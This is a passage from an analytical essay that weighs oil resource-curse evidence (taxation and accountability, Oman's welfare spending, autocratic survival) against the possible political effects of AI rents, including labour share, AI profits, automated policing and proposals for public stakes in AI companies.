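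Two studies of local government come closer to isolating the effect of taxation. For *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler ran an experiment with more than 1,800 people in Blora, a district in Indonesia. She randomly assigned people to hear a public-awareness campaign that presented the district's revenue either as taxes or as a windfall. People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the district's budget and to take political action against its leaders. Because the assignment was random, prior differences between the two groups can't explain the result.

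But the campaign changed how people thought about public money without changing how much tax they paid. The study measured what they did soon afterwards, under an elected government, when taking part required little of them. People willing to sign up to monitor a local budget may not be willing to oppose a dictator for years, which is much riskier.

Luis Martínez's *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Accountability* (2023) studies actual revenue in Colombian towns, which collect property taxes and in some cases also receive oil royalties. Martínez compared the effects of the two using updates to the official land register, which raise property-tax revenue, and changes in the world oil price, which affect royalties. Extra tax revenue improved local public services much more than extra royalties did. Because the same kind of local government received both kinds of money, differences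 between national political systems can't explain the difference.

There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. Taxpayers may feel that the money is theirs and insist on something in return. They may also know more about it, since a property owner sees a tax bill but may have no idea how much the town received in royalties. The second explanation resembles the one that Brollo and colleagues gave for corruption in Brazilian towns. If it is correct, publishing the accounts could help people who paid no tax hold a government to account, though they would still need elections or some other way to punish it.

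Together with the national studies, these results make it fairly likely that taxation has some effect on accountability. They show little about how much accountability would remain if most people stopped paying tax. The Indonesian and Colombian evidence comes from places that held elections throughout.

### Why Oman built schools

Rulers who live on resource rents and don't need taxpayers still sometimes spend heavily on their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) opens with Oman and Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both countries had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades came to power. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only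 from 263 to 109 over the same years, and stayed above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which had little oil income before the mid-1990s. Oman was exporting oil by the end of the 1960s, so it had about 25 more years to spend the money. But 15 years of oil should have been enough for Equatorial Guinea to do better than its much poorer neighbours. Only the president's small circle had access to the money there.

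Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats a ruler faces. In their theory, an autocrat with oil money will normally keep it, because educating people brings him little revenue and may create opponents. He spends the money on health care and schools when an organised movement with popular support tries to take over the central government. These services can win people away from the movement, and oil lets him pay for them without cutting the army's budget. Separatist movements don't have this effect, because better schools are unlikely to satisfy people who want their own state.

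Oman followed this pattern closely. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil was discovered, refused to share the new wealth. His 1968 budget allocated 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then, a rebellion in Dhofar, in the south, had become openly Marxist and wanted to liberate the whole country. In 1970 a second group attacked government forces in the north, and the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew his father with British support.

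Qaboos ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. Total spending more than doubled by 1971 and was still only 92% of revenue. Military spending grew as well. The army defeated the rebels by 1976, and the government kept providing generous services long after the threat had gone.

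British diplomatic records show that Qaboos and his advisers believed at the time that development would prevent a revolution. But Oman had British advisers who had been pressing for schools and hospitals for years, and other countries might not have. Eibl and Hertog therefore tested the idea on a worldwide sample, using a version of the synthetic control method. The table gives the average effect over the 15 years after a serious threat appeared, with the number of countries that faced the threat in brackets.

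| Outcome | Oil-rich, movement seeks to take over the state | Oil-rich, separatist movement | Oil-poor, movement seeks to take over the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary school enrolment, percentage points | +15.0 (9) | +0.4 (4) | −0.5 (13) |
| Primary school enrolment, percentage points | +9.7 (7) | −8.9 (3) | −5.9 (8) |
| Equal access to health care, scale from 0 to 4 | +0.25 (14) | +0.06 (5) | −0.01 (16) |
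| Equal access to education, scale from 0 to 4 | +0.22 (16) | +0.36 (5) | −0.09 (16) |

Only the first column shows improvement in every row, as the theory predicts. The increase in secondary schooling is large, but it is based on nine countries. The separatist column fits the theory less well, since access to education improved more there than in the first column, but with three to five countries, all its figures are hard to interpret. The main result still holds when the Middle East is excluded, which is reassuring because the idea came from Oman. It holds for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, perhaps because left-wing movements make demands that a ruler can meet with schools and clinics.

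Threats don't appear at random either. Neglect may provoke a rebellion, and a country that can organise a mass movement may also be better at running schools. Eibl and Hertog checked that outcomes in threatened countries were not already diverging from those in the comparison group before the threat, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. They did not test whether oil states without such a threat treat people worse than similar states without oil.

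Their study weakens the claim that rentier states always neglect their people, but it supports Drago and Laine's more basic premise that rulers treat people well when people can threaten them. Omanis, for example, got schools after an armed movement frightened the government. Repression also increased after the threats, in both rich and poor countries, so rulers with oil seem to have used welfare and force together.

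*Position*, the 2026 paper on token taxes, wrongly lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Much of its argument about governments' incentives still holds, because Omanis received their schools and clinics from a sultan they could not vote out.

The paper's argument also counts against the token tax it proposes. A successful tax would give governments a large income from AI, which by the paper's reasoning would weaken their incentive to look after people. One possible reply is that the tax would apply to final consumption, so companies might pass it on to customers. Citizens would then pay it, much as they pay value-added tax today. But people who had lost their wages could only pay it out of savings, investments or money from the government.

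## How AI rents compare with oil rents

In the oil studies, results depended on who owned the oil, how the government got its share and how much the rest of the economy relied on oil. The table compares a typical oil state after the nationalisations of the 1970s with AI in late 2026.

| Variable | Oil state since the 1970s | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the asset | The state, often through a national company | Private firms, many of them American |
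| How the government gets its share | It sells the oil, or takes royalties and part of the output | It taxes profits, pay and capital gains |
| Can the asset move abroad? | No | Data centres can't, but models, staff and reported profits can |
| Does it run out? | Yes, usually over decades | No, but chips and models go out of date within years |
| Volatility of income | High, because the world price swings | Very fast growth, with no full boom and bust yet to measure |
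| Buyers | Mostly foreign | Firms, governments and consumers, at home and abroad |
| Workers needed | Few | Few |
| Wages elsewhere | Tend to rise as people spend oil money locally | Could fall wherever AI replaces workers |

The AI column mostly describes the United States. A country that buys its AI from American firms is more like an oil importer, because its people can lose work to AI while the rent goes abroad.

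### Where the profits are

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. It kept about 67 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for production, research and administration. An oil producer that spends $15 to produce a barrel and sells it for $70 keeps 79 cents of each dollar after production costs.

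Some of that $77.5 billion is a normal return on capital, which doesn't count as rent. If Nvidia had $400 billion invested and a normal return were 10% a year, $10 billion of the quarter's income would be normal return and $67.5 billion would be rent. Part of that $67.5 billion rewards earlier research that might have failed, so the true rent is probably smaller, but it would still be very large.

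Companies that build AI models have earned much less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from non-cash accounting charges. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter. But it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to buying computing power from Amazon, Google and others.

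Much of what customers pay for AI goes to the owners of data centres, and from them to chip companies. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, and other customers bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). For now, a government looking for AI rents would find more of them at chip companies than at chatbot companies.

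### What governments collect

The US federal government taxes corporate profits at 21%. By the mid-1970s, oil-exporting governments were keeping nearly all the profits from their oil.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that individual income taxes had supplied 52% of federal revenue so far that fiscal year, while corporate taxes from all companies had supplied around 6%. The average OECD member raises about half its tax revenue from labour and another 30% from consumption, according to *Free Exchange*, a column in *The Economist*. In Saudi Arabia, oil supplies more than half of state revenue. By the warning sign that Drago and Laine proposed, rich countries are far from depending on AI income.

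A more immediate risk is that AI reduces tax revenue from labour without bringing in enough other revenue to replace it. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Price, Martineau and Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organisation RAND, estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers, who pay a great deal of tax, would be hit hardest. The brief puts labour's share of federal revenue at about two-thirds. An earlier RAND report, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), gives 84%, but that figure counts all individual income tax, including tax on dividends and capital gains.

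Price and Suresh expect the outcome to depend on whether displaced workers find new jobs and on how firms price AI. Suppose a company replaces staff who earned $1 million a year and paid $300,000 of it in tax. If a few firms dominate AI and charge high prices, most of the $1 million becomes profit. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour, so the government might collect $150,000 instead of $300,000. If competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost, the savings go to customers as lower prices, and there may be little profit to tax.

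In the second case there would be no AI rents to collect. A state can become a rentier state through AI only if someone keeps selling AI for much more than it costs to supply.

The worry extends to other rich countries. Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (October 2026) warns that governments may find it harder to raise taxes even if growth is higher. It reports that pre-tax corporate earnings in the US grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year. Not all of that came from AI. If companies paid the full 21% on the increase, the government would collect about $250 billion. Going by the RAND comparison, it would collect roughly twice as much if the same amount were paid as wages. Most other rich countries could lose labour taxes too, without hosting the companies whose profits are rising. Many have little room to absorb that loss, since debt is above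 100% of output in most rich economies, according to Reuters' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*.

Other forecasts are less gloomy. Yale's Budget Lab projects that AI-driven growth will raise federal revenue, but by only about half as much by 2030 if a larger share of income goes to capital, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that labour's share of income would have to fall sharply before tax revenue fell at all. The reasoning is simple. If the government takes a fixed fraction of labour income, its revenue stays the same as long as

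new labour share = old labour share ÷ (1 + growth of the economy)

If the labour share is 57% and the economy grows by 5% in dollar terms, the share could fall to 54.3% in a year without reducing revenue. That is a large drop for one year, but it is possible. Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers* that the share, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8% in the second. At that rate, it would fall by 3.6 points in a year, while growth of 5% would make up for only about 2.6. But one quarter does not establish a trend. Even constant revenue would not be enough for a government that had to support millions of people without work.

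### Moving abroad, running out and finding buyers

Governments could seize oil wells in the 1970s because companies could not move the oil fields. AI companies can move more of their assets and profits abroad. A data centre is as fixed as a refinery, but a company can build the next one elsewhere, copy its models to another country, or move its patents to a foreign subsidiary and report the profits there. The economist Kenneth Rogoff (2025) argues that capital is harder to tax than labour because it crosses borders freely and its owners tend to be few and politically powerful.

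Governments can still restrict where AI goes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing products to China. The government did not need to own anything to impose these restrictions, and it earned no revenue from them.

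Drago and Laine are right that the owners of AI have no dwindling reserve to prepare for, but competition can still erode their rents. An oil field with low costs keeps that advantage for decades, while a company with the best model may lose its lead to a rival within months. Staying ahead also takes constant investment in new chips and research.

Income from AI has almost always risen so far, but at an erratic pace. By Williams's figures, Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, which is growth of 147% and then 45%. If growth slowed much further, the company could struggle to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke measured swings in the growth of whole economies, and we can't estimate from a few quarters of one company's sales how large those swings would be in a country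 that relied on AI.

The buyers differ too. An oil state sells most of its oil abroad, so it gets paid even if its own people have no money. AI companies sell largely to businesses whose customers are households, and Price and Suresh note that most households pay for what they consume out of wages. If those wages disappeared, AI companies could lose part of their market, so their owners, unlike oil rulers, would have a reason to want people to have an income.

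People's importance as consumers may not last. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who study how governments could tax an economy run by AI, describe a later stage in which AI systems produce most economic value and also absorb a growing share of resources. Taxes on what people consume would then no longer raise enough money, and people would matter less as customers.

### Private owners in a democracy

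In Saudi Arabia, the people who receive the oil money also govern the country. In the United States, the income from AI goes to shareholders, and the government has to pass a law to get a larger share. Companies can lobby against such a law, fund its opponents' campaigns or challenge it in court.

This looks a little like the oil industry before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit. Andersen and Ross found no harm to democracy from oil in that period. But those companies' owners mostly lived in other countries, while the owners of American AI companies live mainly where the companies operate and can use their money in domestic politics, as the owners of Israel's gas fields did. A few people can also control an AI company. Rijo reports that Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1% of the vote after it sells shares to the public.

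Power could therefore become concentrated in at least two ways that the usual account of oil leaves out. Company owners could gain so much influence over officials that elections matter less, or a government could use its power over exports and contracts to make the companies serve its ends. Private ownership gives some protection against a ruler who wants the money, but it does not limit the owners' influence.

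Private firms matter in autocracies too. China's most advanced models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu rather than from the Communist Party or state agencies. But the owners of these companies would find it much harder than owners in a democracy to refuse a demand from the government.

### What happens to workers

Producing oil takes few people, and designing chips seems to as well. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and administrative staff, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, or 8% of its revenue. But an oil boom usually raises wages outside the industry, which is how Dutch disease starts. AI could instead lower wages across many occupations at once because, unlike oil, it could do the work of teachers or accountants.

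American workers' share of income is already at a record low. Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income between July and September 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Unless the share recovers, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 52.8% is higher because it also counts part of what self-employed people earn. On that measure the share was 63.9% in early 2000, so much of the decline happened before AI could have caused it.

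A falling labour share also can't tell us whether workers are worse off. Suppose a country's income is $100, of which $60 is wages.

| | Wages | Other income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $60 | $40 | 60% |
| After an oil boom | $65 | $70 | 48% |
| After AI replaces some workers | $50 | $54 | 48% |

The labour share falls to 48% in both cases, but workers gain $5 in the first and lose $10 in the second. To see whether AI is making people poorer, we would need to know how wages themselves have changed.

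### Automating officials and police

Rulers with oil money have always had to pay people to cooperate. Gulf monarchies could hire foreigners when they distrusted their own citizens, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a private company half a billion dollars to assemble a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. But foreign soldiers can still refuse orders. If AI could do the work of officials and police, a ruler might need far fewer people of any nationality.

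*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article that Gunitsky, a political scientist, wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*. The article starts from an old problem for dictators. A capable general or minister is useful but also well placed to launch a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal mediocrities and end up with a badly run state.

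Governments can get around this by using AI to watch subordinates more closely. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Governments could also use AI to replace subordinates. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters don't exist and "don't need a salary or insurance". In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The last two are statements of intent, so they are better evidence of what these governments want than of what AI can do for them.

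Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that automation would free a dictator from unreliable people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. They could hide a warning or switch off a camera network during a coup. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to choose emperors. Russia seems to recognise that it depends on such people. When IT specialists fled after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the government let tech workers defer military service and subsidised their mortgages.

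Local governments began to abandon Zero Trust in 2019, under pressure from the officials it was monitoring. Those officials still had enough power to resist, but they might not have if the state had needed fewer of them.

Most autocracies would also have to rent advanced AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre that the Emirates are building in Abu Dhabi, so part of the country's plan depends on companies that are subject to American law. The Commerce Department's order in June showed that the US government can cut off access to a model. State oil companies don't face a comparable risk, because nobody abroad can switch off their wells.

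These limits could weaken as AI improves. Gunitsky thinks AI systems won't run themselves in the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects them to do so soon. Even if the limits hold, a ruler who has to keep a few hundred engineers happy can still ignore millions of farmers and shop workers.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a problem with automated policing called the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for calling someone a threat. Suppose 1,000 people out of 10 million are plotting against the government. A low threshold might flag 900 of the plotters along with 1% of everyone else, about 100,000 innocent people. A high threshold might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss 500 plotters. The ruler has to choose between provoking a backlash and overlooking real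 opponents.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better engineering can't remove this dilemma. That is true as long as predictions are imperfect, but a more accurate system would make both kinds of error rarer. The backlash also matters only if people can still threaten the government. Their example is the protests that preceded the end of China's zero-covid lockdowns in late 2022, which were mainly about a health policy and are weak evidence about errors in prediction.

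There is little evidence so far on how AI has affected repression. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they consider AI a big factor because it has made surveillance cheap enough for poorer governments. But the score also covers internet shutdowns, which don't require AI. They add that technology helps protesters too, citing the young people in Nepal and Bangladesh who organised through social media and forced their leaders from office.

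### Public stakes in AI companies

Several proposals would give the American public a direct share of AI profits. The largest is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as giving the public a 50% stake in the major AI companies, held in a fund worth about $7 trillion. An independent commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm people. The fund would pay families a dividend of 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,000 per American.

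OpenAI has made milder suggestions. Its industrial policy paper proposes a fund that would pay returns directly to citizens, including those who own no investments (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*). It also suggests that governments consider higher taxes on capital gains and corporate profits (Financial Times, *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*). Critics at Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial" because parts of it read like advertising. OpenAI later proposed that it and other large AI companies give the government 5% of their shares, but a news report then alleged that chief executive Sam Altman had privately rejected the plan.

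To compare these stakes with the oil takeovers, we can work out how much of each $100 of profit would belong to the government or the public. For AI, we assume that companies pay the full 21% tax and that shareholders own the rest, including any profit the companies reinvest.

| Arrangement | Public share of $100 of profit |
|---|---|
| US corporate tax alone | $21 |
| Tax and a 5% stake | $25 |
| Oil exporters, early 1960s | $50 |
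| Tax and a 50% stake | $60.50 |
| Oil exporters, 1974 | $98 |

OpenAI's proposal would hardly change who gets the money. Sanders's would give the public a larger share than oil-producing governments had in the early 1960s, but a much smaller share than they had after the takeovers.

Cameron objects that the fund could not keep its votes while paying families. Technology companies pay small dividends, so the fund would have to raise the money by selling shares, and would lose influence as it sold them. This objection is fair for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which need their cash for research and computing power, but weaker for companies that buy back their own shares. If the fund owns 50 of a company's 100 shares and the company buys back 10, five of them from the fund, the fund receives cash and still owns half the company. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in one quarter,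 mostly through buybacks.

A fund could spread the rents or make AI more like the state-owned oil industry, depending mainly on who gets the cash and who controls the fund's votes. If the money went straight to families, as Alaska's oil dividend does, the government could not spend it and would still need to collect taxes. If it went into the budget while labour taxes were shrinking, the government would come to rely on AI profits much as Gulf states rely on oil.

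The votes could be more dangerous than the money. A president who filled the commission with allies would have a say in running every major AI company, which is close to the power a ruler has over a national oil company. This is plausible because the federal government has already taken direct stakes in as many as thirty companies under President Trump, who said in October of an AI stake, "I might." The scholars whose proposal Sanders adopted warn in a piece for the LPE Project that corrupt backroom deals could replace a public fund if Congress doesn't act.

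The fund would also create conflicting incentives. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but families would receive less whenever the commission slowed it, and more when companies made money by replacing workers. Norway avoids much of this conflict by investing its oil money in thousands of foreign companies outside the oil business. The columnist Andrew Leahey suggests a model closer to Norway's, in which the government taxes AI and invests the revenue through a sovereign wealth fund.

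A government could also leave AI companies privately owned and tax income from capital more heavily. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* predicts that this would work better than a special tax on AI. Officials would not gain votes in the companies. But if wages became a small part of the economy, this government too would get most of its money from a few owners of capital, and would have reason to listen to them first.

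## Which findings carry over to AI, and how far they should move a forecast

AI rents differ from oil rents in who owns them, who buys the product and what happens to wages, but listing these differences doesn't settle whether the oil evidence applies to AI. Any two settings differ in countless ways, most of which may not matter. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that researchers who discuss whether a result holds elsewhere mostly list "threats", things that could go wrong, and rarely state the assumptions under which the result would hold. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect researchers do this because naming threats looks prudent, while naming an assumption invites attack.

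### Four tests for transfer

Their main example is a treatment that researchers have tested on people of different ages in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well at any given age in both cities, the researchers can keep the Los Angeles result for each age group and reweight it:

effect in the new place = sum of (effect in each group × that group's share of the new place)

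The same calculation works for countries. Suppose oil lowers an autocracy's democracy score by 3 points and has no effect on a democracy's. If two-thirds of oil-rich countries are autocracies, the average effect is −2 points. If a quarter of the countries that depend on AI rents were autocracies, the average effect there would be −0.75 points. We could work this out before any such country existed.

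But this is valid only if the effect within each group is the same in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show how it fails if researchers record people's language skills instead of their age. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be older or younger than people with the same skill in Los Angeles, and the treatment's effect depends on age, not skill. "Democracy" might be a stand-in, as language skill is here. If oil-rich democracies stayed democratic because they were wealthy, the result for democracies would mislead us about a poor democracy with AI rents.

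A selection diagram shows what causes what and marks every variable that might work differently in the new setting. Some of these differences are harmless. Oil wealth comes from geology and AI wealth from engineers and chip factories, but this doesn't matter as long as the money has the same effects once it arrives. Automated policing would be a more serious difference if it changed how a government responds to protests. If every variable needs a mark, the two settings share no mechanism and no findings carry over.

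A finding about oil should pass four tests before anyone uses it in a forecast about AI.

1. The finding is robust at its source. Pearl and Bareinboim start from a randomised trial, so they can take the original effect as given. Nobody assigned oil to countries at random, so a forecaster first has to judge whether oil caused the result and whether it holds up with other data and methods.

2. Its mechanism operates in the new setting. "Oil keeps autocrats in power" is too vague to transfer. "Oil money pays for police and public jobs" is specific enough to check, because we can ask whether money from AI would pay for them too.

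3. The new case lies within the range of cases studied. If no democracy in the data relied heavily on resources, the data can't show what heavy reliance does to a democracy, however many lightly dependent democracies they include.

4. Its variables have measurable counterparts. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) summarises work by Slough and Tyson, who ask whether two studies match in their treatment, in what they compare it with and in how they measure the outcome. The comparison is the awkward part for AI. Many countries have no oil, but soon there may be no country without AI.

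The treatment is easier to match, since economists could measure AI rent as a share of a country's output much as they do for oil. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates this share, which settles at about an eighth in the baseline. It reaches about a quarter if AI companies gain pricing power as automation spreads, and nearly half if AI also takes over a growing share of the economy. Nobody knows the future share to within a factor of four.

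### What the oil data can't separate

The range test is harder to pass than it looks, because a new case can combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) took experiments with small loans in seven countries and tried to predict one country's result from the other six. The countries differed in interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promoted the loans. A model that allowed for curved effects and interactions had nine terms to estimate, but six countries give only five independent comparisons. More borrowers in the same countries would make each comparison more precise but would not add a sixth, and more years of data on Kuwait have much the same limitation.

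Here is a simplified version of the problem for autocracies, using the yearly rates of democratisation that Andersen and Ross found for 1981 to 2002.

| Autocracy | Government has rent to spend? | People pay substantial taxes? | Yearly chance of becoming a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little oil | No | Yes | 3.70% |
| Oil producer | Yes | No | 1.56% |
| Taxes AI companies and its people | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

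Even if oil caused the whole gap of 2.14 percentage points and the effects of the two differences simply add up, we know only their combined effect. If the money caused all the harm, the last country's chance would be 1.56%. If the lack of taxation caused all of it, the chance would be 3.70%, and if each caused half, 2.63%. Real oil states don't all tax their people equally lightly, so the actual data separate the two effects a little. But no country in the data has automated its police, and no statistical method can estimate the effect of something that never varied.

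Extrapolating too far in a familiar direction also fails. By the same arithmetic, an autocracy with twice the rent and twice the tax cut would have a yearly chance of 3.70 − 4.28 = −0.58%, which is impossible. The relationship must stop being linear before that point, but the oil data don't show where.

Boyarsky and colleagues found how much this can matter. Bosnia and Morocco had almost the same result, a gain of about 80 units of household revenue. But 46% of the distance between Bosnia and the average of its six comparison countries lay outside the variation those countries covered, and for Morocco it was 89%. Under the same three assumptions, the prediction ranged from 37 to 127 for Bosnia and from −1,653 to 4,763 for Morocco. Even the Bosnian prediction needed a strong assumption about how loan terms interact, and leaving out any one of the six countries made it impossible to tell a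 gain from a loss. Boyarsky and colleagues advise adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the answer.

### Six findings

The table applies the four tests to six findings from the oil literature.

| Finding | Robust at source? | Mechanism works with AI? | Within range? | Measurable counterpart? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence slows growth | No | Doubtful | No | Yes | Leave it out |
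| Autocracies with oil last longer | Fairly, since about 1980 | Probably | In part | Yes | Use the direction, heavily discounted |
| No average effect on democracies | In part | Unclear | Only for small rents | Poor | No reassurance about large rents |
| Earlier institutions protect | Weakly | Perhaps | Barely | In part | Plausible, but gives no number |
| Harm only when the state captures the rent | In part | For harm done by the state | In part | Yes | Half of it transfers |
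| Less taxation weakens accountability | Fairly, for local government | Probably | No | Yes | Use the direction, size unknown |

### Growth and the survival of autocrats

AI dependence could plausibly slow growth. A country that sold AI services to the world might develop Dutch disease, and its income could swing with the fortunes of a few companies.

The original finding that resource wealth slows growth is too weak to build on. The link mostly disappears when researchers measure resources per person instead of as a share of the economy. Smith found that resource discoveries raised income over the long term and reduced infant deaths. The proposed mechanism, Dutch disease, also fits AI badly. It slows growth by drawing people and money away from the industry where productivity improves fastest, and in an AI boom that industry would probably be AI itself. Forecasters can drop this finding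 without weakening the intelligence-curse argument, which assumes enormous growth anyway.

The finding that oil helps autocracies last is much better supported. It holds with country fixed effects if the harm starts in the 1980s, and it fits what happened when oil production declined. Its most obvious mechanism also carries over easily to AI, because a ruler can pay police and supporters with money from any source. If a Gulf monarchy replaced a third of its oil income with profits from data centres it owned, it would still have the same ruling family, army and spending habits, so the oil evidence should apply to it almost unchanged.

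Few autocracies are likely to be in that position, because most will buy their AI from abroad and collect little rent from it. The date of the finding is another problem. The gap between oil states and other autocracies opened while the others were democratising unusually fast, and Andersen and Ross themselves warn that we might learn little about one era from a causal relationship found in another. They add that a finding can be tied to its period and still be true. A finding of that kind would apply to AI only if the coming decades resembled the 1980s and 1990s in the ways that mattered.

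Forecasters can still reasonably expect an autocrat who collects large AI rents to be harder to remove than one who doesn't. Of the six findings, this one is the most likely to carry over to AI, and the only one with rates they can use.

### Democracies and their institutions

Studies of oil discoveries, price booms and the survival of governments mostly find that resources have little effect on democracies on average. This finding probably carries over to AI when the rents are small. A democracy whose government collects 2 or 3% of GDP from AI companies is well within the range of the data, and nothing in the data suggests that such revenue would end its democracy.

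The findings carry over less well when rents are large. The AI forecasts concern governments that get most of their revenue from AI, and the most resource-dependent democracy that Wiens and colleagues could study was Norway. Polity scores are also a poor match for the outcome in the forecasts, because people could lose much of their influence while elections continued, and the scores might not change.

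The idea that good institutions offer protection if they come first is attractive because rich democracies already have courts, parliaments and tax offices, and large AI rents are only starting to arrive. Drago and Laine go further and write that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse.

But the evidence comes from very few countries, and the two protected democracies in the study by Masi and Ricciuti had little oil for the size of their economies. The mechanism may also change with AI. Institutions restrain a ruler partly because judges, officials and soldiers can refuse to cooperate, and AI could replace those people in a way that oil did not.

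Competition between states could add a pressure that Norway never faced. In their essay on the social contract, Drago and Laine cite an argument by MacInnes and colleagues that states can't freely choose how to organise themselves, because rivals with a more competitive structure may defeat them. If countries that spent heavily on people without jobs fell behind countries that spent the money on AI, even a well-run democracy would have a reason to cut back. Norway could share its oil money without losing ground to Saudi Arabia. The argument is theoretical, and Drago and Laine acknowledge that the most competitive states have so far mostly treated their people well. But it makes Norway's success weak evidence about a world of rival AI powers. Building strong institutions before the money arrives still looks sensible, but we can't tell from the data how much protection they would give.

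### Who gets the rent and who pays the tax

If oil harms democracy only when the government captures the rent, AI looks fairly safe for now, because most of its profits go to private shareholders. If AI rent were an eighth of output, a 21% tax on it would raise about 2.6% of output. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the option that raises the most for a British government yields about 5.2% of output. If that government spent 40% of output, AI revenue would fund 13% of its budget, less than half the share that oil funds in Norway.

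The word "only" is the weak part of the claim. The private owners in the early oil data were mostly foreign, and Israel's gas companies show that domestic owners can put pressure on officials even when the state does not depend on rent. In the forum thread about *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago quoted Cooper's description of oil states as "spigot" economies, where whoever controls the tap collects the rent. With AI, a company may have that control and collect the rent.

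So half of this finding applies to AI. The oil evidence becomes more relevant as a government collects more AI rent, and a government that took over its AI companies would make its country much more like an oil state. The other half, that private ownership makes rents harmless, has too little evidence to support it.

The link between taxation and accountability has the clearest counterpart in AI, because any finance ministry can work out how much of its revenue comes from ordinary residents. It also has some of the best causal evidence, from Indonesia and Colombia. Taxpayers are more watchful either because they feel the money is theirs or because they know more about it, and neither reason depends on oil.

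Nobody has studied a country where most people stop paying tax because they have stopped earning. Untaxed citizens of the Gulf states mostly had jobs or government support. People who had lost their wages might have more reason to make demands but less power to enforce them. They might also keep paying sales taxes, which would preserve part of the link between taxation and accountability. We should expect some loss of accountability if AI rents replace taxes on people, but we can't tell from the local studies whether it would be slight or severe. The local finding deserves more attention in forecasts about democracies than the cross-country results do, because it describes how accountability can weaken while elections continue.

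### Could AI's effect be stronger than oil's?

Drago and Laine would object that these tests treat every difference between oil and AI as a reason for doubt, even though the differences could make AI more harmful than oil. They expect AI to replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers, so on this view AI would do at least as much harm as oil has.

Andersen and colleagues found that democracy scores in oil states rose after oil production peaked. If AI rents never decline, a similar rise may never come. Eibl and Hertog found that the threat of being overthrown made oil-rich rulers more generous, and surveillance and automated weapons could remove that threat.

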